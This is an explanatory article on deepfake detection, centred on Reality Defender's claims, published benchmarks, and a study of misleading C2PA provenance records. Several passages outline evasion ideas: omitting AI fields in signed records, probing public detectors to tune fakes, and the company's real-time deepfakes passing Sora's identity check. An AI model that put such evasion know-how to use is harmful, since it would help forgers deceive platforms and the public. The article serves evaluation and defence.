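Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, show how easily someone can produce a misleading record. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and added an invisible watermark with a tool from Meta. They then signed a C2PA record for each image that described only a human edit and left out the field for AI generation. The standard permits this omission, so they didn't have to break any cryptography. The public Content Credentials checker showed the same test image as AI-generated with an accurate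 record and as human-edited with the misleading one. It warned that it didn't recognise the researchers' certificate, but a certificate from a trusted issuer would have avoided the warning.

The researchers then wrote a check that looks for contradictions between the record and the watermark. It correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including versions that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. This is good evidence that the gap is easy to close when both signals are present, but weaker evidence about real attacks, because the researchers used one unusually robust watermark and didn't try to remove it. If a forger did remove it, nothing would contradict the misleading record. Nemecek and colleagues suggest adding frequency analysis and AI classifiers, which don't depend on any label. This is probably the best argument for including Colman's kind of detection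 even in a system that relies on labels.

### Who should run the checks?

Colman wants platforms to scan files when people upload them. He told the senators that YouTube already checks uploads for violence, images of minors and copyrighted songs, and that scanning for AI would be "just another check within that same flow". Waiting for users to notice a fake takes too long. By his account, people had shared the Pentagon image millions of times before X's Community Notes flagged it.

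Colman also does not expect users to spot fakes themselves. He told Fast Company that since OpenAI launched Sora, even people with 5 to 25 years of experience in the field had mistaken fakes for real videos or real videos for fakes. He wants detection to work like antivirus software. In an interview, *The Danger Of AI Deepfakes With Reality Defender CEO Ben Colman* (Witts, 2024), he recalled that people once had to choose which files to scan, but now their email provider blocks a virus before they see it.

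Colman's comparison with existing upload checks is weaker than he makes it sound. He told Help Net Security that checks for child abuse imagery often compare files with a database of known material, and that building such a database for deepfakes would be futile. A match with a known file is stronger evidence than a detector's score for a new file, which is an estimate. In the example of a million uploads, more than nine out of ten flagged files would be genuine, so a platform would need a stricter cut-off or a second signal before it added a "may be fake" notice. Upload checks also can't cover end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp. Gupta pointed out at the hearing that people share many fake nude images through these services, where the company can't scan them.

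But giving users the same scores wouldn't make any of this easier, because someone scrolling past a video can do almost none of the checks a platform can. A platform can read a file's labels before it strips them, compare them with a detector's score, check the account's history and send doubtful cases to trained staff.

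## How often are detectors wrong, and can they keep up with new generators?

Colman wrote on Hacker News, as bpcrd, that no detection method is 100% accurate and that there will be occasional false positives and false negatives. He also wrote that detection has proved harder than Reality Defender expected when it began in 2021. He said internal and independently verified tests gave the company "the lowest error rates currently available", but he didn't link to those tests. The outside tests that name the company support his claim only in part, and they cover only images.

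### Limits in the training data

A detector that does well on impersonations of people, the main focus of Colman's tests, may not do as well on a fake photograph of a burning building. It may also work better for some groups of people than for others. Colman told Help Net Security that training data must represent the population's accents, dialects, skin tones and facial asymmetry, and must include matching real media as well as fakes. If a training set contains many cloned voices with a Scottish accent but few real Scottish speakers, the detector may treat the accent itself as a sign of AI. A bank that uses it would then doubt more of its real Scottish customers.

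Some evidence supports this concern. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source audio detectors were about 7% less accurate on speech in languages other than English, even after retraining on recent examples. It found no significant difference by skin colour in images, but the image detectors did so badly overall that a difference would have been hard to see.

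Colman also needs more data of every kind. In October 2024 he told WIRED that access to it was a critical challenge, according to long excerpts from the article in Slashdot's *Startup Can Identify Deepfake Video In Real Time*. He hoped partnerships with other companies would fill the gaps.

### The race with new generators

A detector can go out of date without anyone changing it:

1. Engineers train it on fakes from existing generators. It picks up the traces that those generators leave, such as the frequency spike described earlier.
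2. Someone releases a generator that builds images differently and leaves no spike, or leaves one at another frequency.
3. The detector no longer finds the traces it relies on, so it passes more fakes as real.
4. The engineers collect output from the new generator, retrain the detector and test it again. Until they finish, fakes from that generator are harder to catch.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on political images from social media. The detectors came from a finished research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. One, designed to detect GAN images, classified 99.4% of the fakes as real. The researchers suspect that narrow training data and a lack of updates were to blame.

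In his August 2025 launch post, Colman wrote that new generation methods appear every few weeks and "invalidate prior assumptions". A few hours later, though, he told a commenter that retraining often isn't necessary, because accuracy "seems to transfer well across a given deepfake technique". New diffusion models, for example, tend to leave artifacts similar to those of older ones.

Both statements can be true if most new generators are variations on a familiar technique. Suppose a new generator appears every three weeks, or about 17 a year, and only two of them use a technique the detector has never seen. The company then has to check all 17 but retrain only twice. Even one new technique can still lower the overall catch rate. If the detector catches 95% of fakes from familiar techniques and 50% from a new one, and the new technique accounts for a fifth of all fakes, the overall rate falls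 to 86% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%), and the share of fakes it misses nearly triples, from 5% to 14%.

Evidence from other detectors fits this explanation only partly. Chandra and colleagues found that two open-source video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a technique unfamiliar to the detectors. After retraining on a set that included other diffusion videos, the gap shrank to 5.4%. However, *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which detectors lost substantial accuracy on generators that were missing from their training data. Colman gave no figures for how his own models perform on a new generator before retraining, which someone would need to judge his claim.

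A commenter in the bpcrd thread asked how long the company takes to respond to a new generator, and whether it would catch a criminal group that trained its own generator using a publicly known design and never released it. Colman doesn't appear to have replied. If he is right about techniques, the private generator should leave familiar traces because its design is known. But if the design is also new, his engineers have nothing to train on until somebody catches one of the fakes.

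### Getting ahead of new generators

Colman's main remedy, as he told Help Net Security, is for detection companies to follow AI research and prepare for new methods before anyone turns them into products. He also recommends early access to unreleased generators, which would let the companies train on the output in advance. Reality Defender made a deal with ElevenLabs after the fake Biden call. In *2026 Deepfake Outlook*, Colman borrows a more reactive method from cybersecurity, building in protection as soon as a new kind of fake appears in circulation.

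Early access could remove the delay in the fourth step, but only for generators whose makers agree to it. Colman criticises labelling for the same dependence on cooperation. This matters less for detection, because a detector may still identify output from a generator it was not trained on. Open-source generators are also easier to handle in detection than in labelling, since a detection company can download them on the day of release and make as many training examples as it likes.

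### Can forgers use the detector too?

Several people on Hacker News objected that forgers can use a public detector to test their fakes. In principle, someone could repeatedly change a fake and resubmit it, keeping the changes that lower the score. With enough attempts, they could even use the scores to train a new generator.

Colman replied that Reality Defender sees who signs up and quickly notices abnormal traffic, and that 50 free scans a month are too few for an attacker to learn anything useful. Another commenter estimated that training a generator this way would take thousands or tens of thousands of images. This is a decent answer to the worry about training, but paying customers can buy more scans, so the company would have to rely on its monitoring to catch misuse.

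This defense is weaker against a targeted attack. A commenter who works on bot detection asked about somebody who opens a free account, tests a single image and then uses it against one victim. That person doesn't need to learn how the detector works and produces almost no traffic to notice. The commenter thought such attacks were very hard to stop in advance, but suggested that companies could share records of submitted files and look for duplicates. Colman said only that his company has "plenty" of methods and would rather not reveal them.

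Secrecy is reasonable here, but it makes detectors harder for outsiders to evaluate. Chandra and colleagues face the same trade-off with their test files. They restrict access to people at research institutions or people who can show they work on deepfake detection, partly because forgers could use the files to develop fakes that evade detectors.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Researchers long tested detectors mainly on fakes made in laboratories, which made the detectors look more accurate than they were. The 2026 review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* lists one detector that scored around 99% on two collections of laboratory fakes but about 80% on fakes from the internet.

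Chandra and colleagues built Deepfake-Eval-2024 from files that people had flagged as possibly AI-made during 2024. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service that journalists and fact-checkers used, and others from X's Community Notes. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites in 52 languages. Because people often submitted files they couldn't judge for themselves, the collection probably contains more hard cases than an ordinary social media feed.

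The researchers measured performance mainly by AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They report that the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with the older test sets. A fall of about half takes a nearly perfect detector down to guessing. The video figure may be a little high, because the three video detectors in the paper's main comparison fell from an average of 0.93 to 0.55, or about 41%.

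Commercial detectors did better. The researchers tested 22 models from seven companies, including Reality Defender, in versions available in December 2024. None of the companies saw the test files beforehand. The best model for each medium reached 78% accuracy on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the researchers couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. Their contracts barred them from saying which company produced which result, so the paper doesn't show how Reality Defender did.

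When the head of the labelling team checked a sample of the human analysts' labels, she or he disagreed with the analysts on fewer than 10% of files. The researchers concluded that a good detector should be at least 90% accurate, but no commercial model reached that level.

Commercial detectors may also have only a small lead over open-source ones. After retraining on part of the collection, the best open-source detectors reached 75% on video and 86% on audio, close to the commercial results. Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies' advantage comes mostly from their training data, which would explain why Colman worries so much about access to it. On images, one simple open-source model learned to call everything fake when Chandra's team retrained it, and scored 63%. But *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports 81% on the same benchmark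 from a reworked version of that approach, one point behind the best commercial model.

Even after retraining, the video detectors were about 17% less accurate on videos that mixed real and fake faces, and about 35% less accurate when the manipulation wasn't in a face. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the design of most video detectors, which are built on the assumption that a fake is fake throughout and that the evidence is in the face. Background music also lowered the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18%. These figures are for open-source models, but a buyer should probably test commercial ones under the same conditions.

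### Tests that name Reality Defender

Two later studies identified Reality Defender by name when reporting its results. Lin and colleagues tested nine commercial tools in September 2025 on political images from social media. They arranged their own access to the tools, and the US National Science Foundation supported the work. In July 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues published a comparison of 36 systems, using 100 images they had chosen to be difficult. These included face swaps on genuine selfies, stills from AI videos and real photographs with small AI edits. Most were no more than 256 pixels on the longer side, which leaves little fine detail to examine.

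| | Lin and colleagues, September 2025 | Deshmukh and colleagues, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 232 political images | 100 difficult images |
| Reality Defender's accuracy | 93.5% | 85% |
| Accuracy from always answering "fake" | About 86% | 79% |
| Fakes it caught | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| Real images it flagged | About 12% (inferred) | 9.5% (2 of 21) |
| Its rank | Most accurate of 9 commercial tools | Second of 36 systems |

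Accuracy alone makes both results look better than they are, because about 86% of the images were fake and a program that always answered "fake" would also have scored well. Lin and colleagues don't report how many real images Reality Defender flagged, but their other figures are enough to calculate the rate. The detector got 6.5% of all images wrong. It missed 5.5% of the fakes, which make up about 4.8% of all images. The remaining 1.7% must be real images that it flagged. Since about 14% of the images were real, it flagged about 12% of them.

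Deshmukh and colleagues deal with the imbalance by ranking systems on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that calls everything fake. Reality Defender caught 66 fakes, missed 13, passed 19 real images and flagged 2, so its coefficient is:

(66 × 19 − 2 × 13) / √(68 × 79 × 21 × 32) ≈ 0.65

The four numbers under the square root are the totals of images the detector flagged as fake, images it passed as real, actual fakes and actual real images. Neural Defend, another commercial detector, came first with 0.88, and Google's Gemini came third with 0.39.

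Reality Defender's second place depends partly on the cut-off, which the researchers set at 0.5 for every system. Hive, a rival company's detector, caught only 30% of the fakes at that cut-off but flagged no real images. Hive was about as good as Reality Defender at scoring fakes higher than real images, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.89, so a customer who lowered Hive's cut-off might get similar results from the two. Reality Defender would have come fourth by AUC alone.

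On these results, Reality Defender is one of the better image detectors but not clearly the best, so Colman's claim of the "lowest error rates" has mixed support. A month after he made the claim, Reality Defender had the best overall accuracy in the test by Lin and colleagues, although a tool from the identity-checking company Incode missed fewer fakes among the images it accepted. In the 2026 test, Reality Defender made 15 mistakes on 100 images, while Neural Defend made 4 on the 99 it judged.

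The samples are also small. Even if the 21 real images had been a random sample, 2 false alarms would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 30%. That range is too wide to tell whether the product is usable or would swamp a large platform with false alarms.

Neither study tested Reality Defender on video or audio, where much of the fraud that worries its customers takes place. Lin and colleagues tested three other commercial tools on political videos, and all three were less accurate than a program that always answered "fake". A bank considering Reality Defender for phone calls would need to test it with the bank's own callers and phone lines.

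### The company's Sora test

Reality Defender's best-known demonstration targeted Sora, the video app that OpenAI launched on 30 September 2025 with its Sora 2 model. The app let people put their own likeness into AI videos after a live identity check. In *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours*, Colman writes that his researchers used public footage of chief executives and entertainers to build real-time deepfakes that could turn their heads and read out numbers on request. Every attempt passed Sora's check. Reality Defender's own software flagged all the material as synthetic with over 95% confidence.

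Ostrovsky (2025) reported the test for TIME in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*. Colman said "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. OpenAI's spokesperson called the deepfake system sophisticated and said the company was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse, but didn't deny that the researchers had got past the system.

The test is good evidence that Sora's identity check was weak, but it is much less useful for judging Reality Defender's accuracy. The company made the fakes itself, so they weren't a sample of what criminals use or of what Sora 2 produces. Colman doesn't give the number of fakes, and a perfect score on a few means little. If there were ten, a detector that misses a quarter of such fakes would still have about a 6% chance of catching them all (0.75¹⁰). He also reports no results for genuine videos, so readers can't calculate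 a false positive rate.

Buyers have reason to be careful with any vendor's accuracy claims. Lin and colleagues note that several detection companies advertise accuracy above 98% or 99%, but four of the nine image tools the researchers tested scored below 65%.

### Did detection close the gap in 2026?

In his outlook for 2026, Colman predicted that detection "closes the gap". He expected deepfakes to become more common and more convincing, and admitted that his company's PhDs had labelled at least one fake as real in internal tests. But he argued that good detectors would still identify deepfakes because they are made to fool humans, not machines.

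This argument holds only while forgers don't have to get past detectors. Once banks scan every call, a fraudster needs a voice that gets past the scanner as well as the employee. Colman also writes in the same article that generators now "routinely hide their own artifacts", and his detectors look for those artifacts.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, has become much more pessimistic. In June, PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reported his self-doubt, and in July, Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported that deepfakes were evading tools he had created. Colman would agree that human eyes are unreliable, but the failure of Farid's own tools is harder to reconcile with Colman's forecast. Farid's experience doesn't measure how well commercial detectors work, though,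 and Neural Defend's 96% on difficult images suggests that software can still do well.

No published test shows whether the forecast is right. Reality Defender's accuracy was lower in July 2026 than in September 2025, but the later images were chosen to be harder, so the two figures don't establish a decline. To find out whether the gap is closing, someone would have to test the same detectors every few months on new fakes already in circulation, before the companies could train on them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) still describes a wide gap between laboratory and real-world results, and cites a benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

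Even a detector that is usually right can create the false confidence that Ziv warned about in August 2026. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, 99% of the images that the best commercial image detector flagged were fake, but it caught only 71% of the fakes. The collection had about 1,190 fake images and 760 real ones, so the detector must have passed roughly 345 fakes along with 750 real images, which means nearly a third of the images it passed as real were fake.

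That share would be far lower on a platform where fakes are rare, but they may not stay rare. In October 2026, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. This is one expert's estimate, and "fake" may cover more than deepfakes. If it's roughly right, a clean result from a detector is weak reassurance about the posts that most people see. Reality Defender's lowest verdict is "authentic", which invites false confidence, and "no manipulation found" would be closer to what the software can establish.
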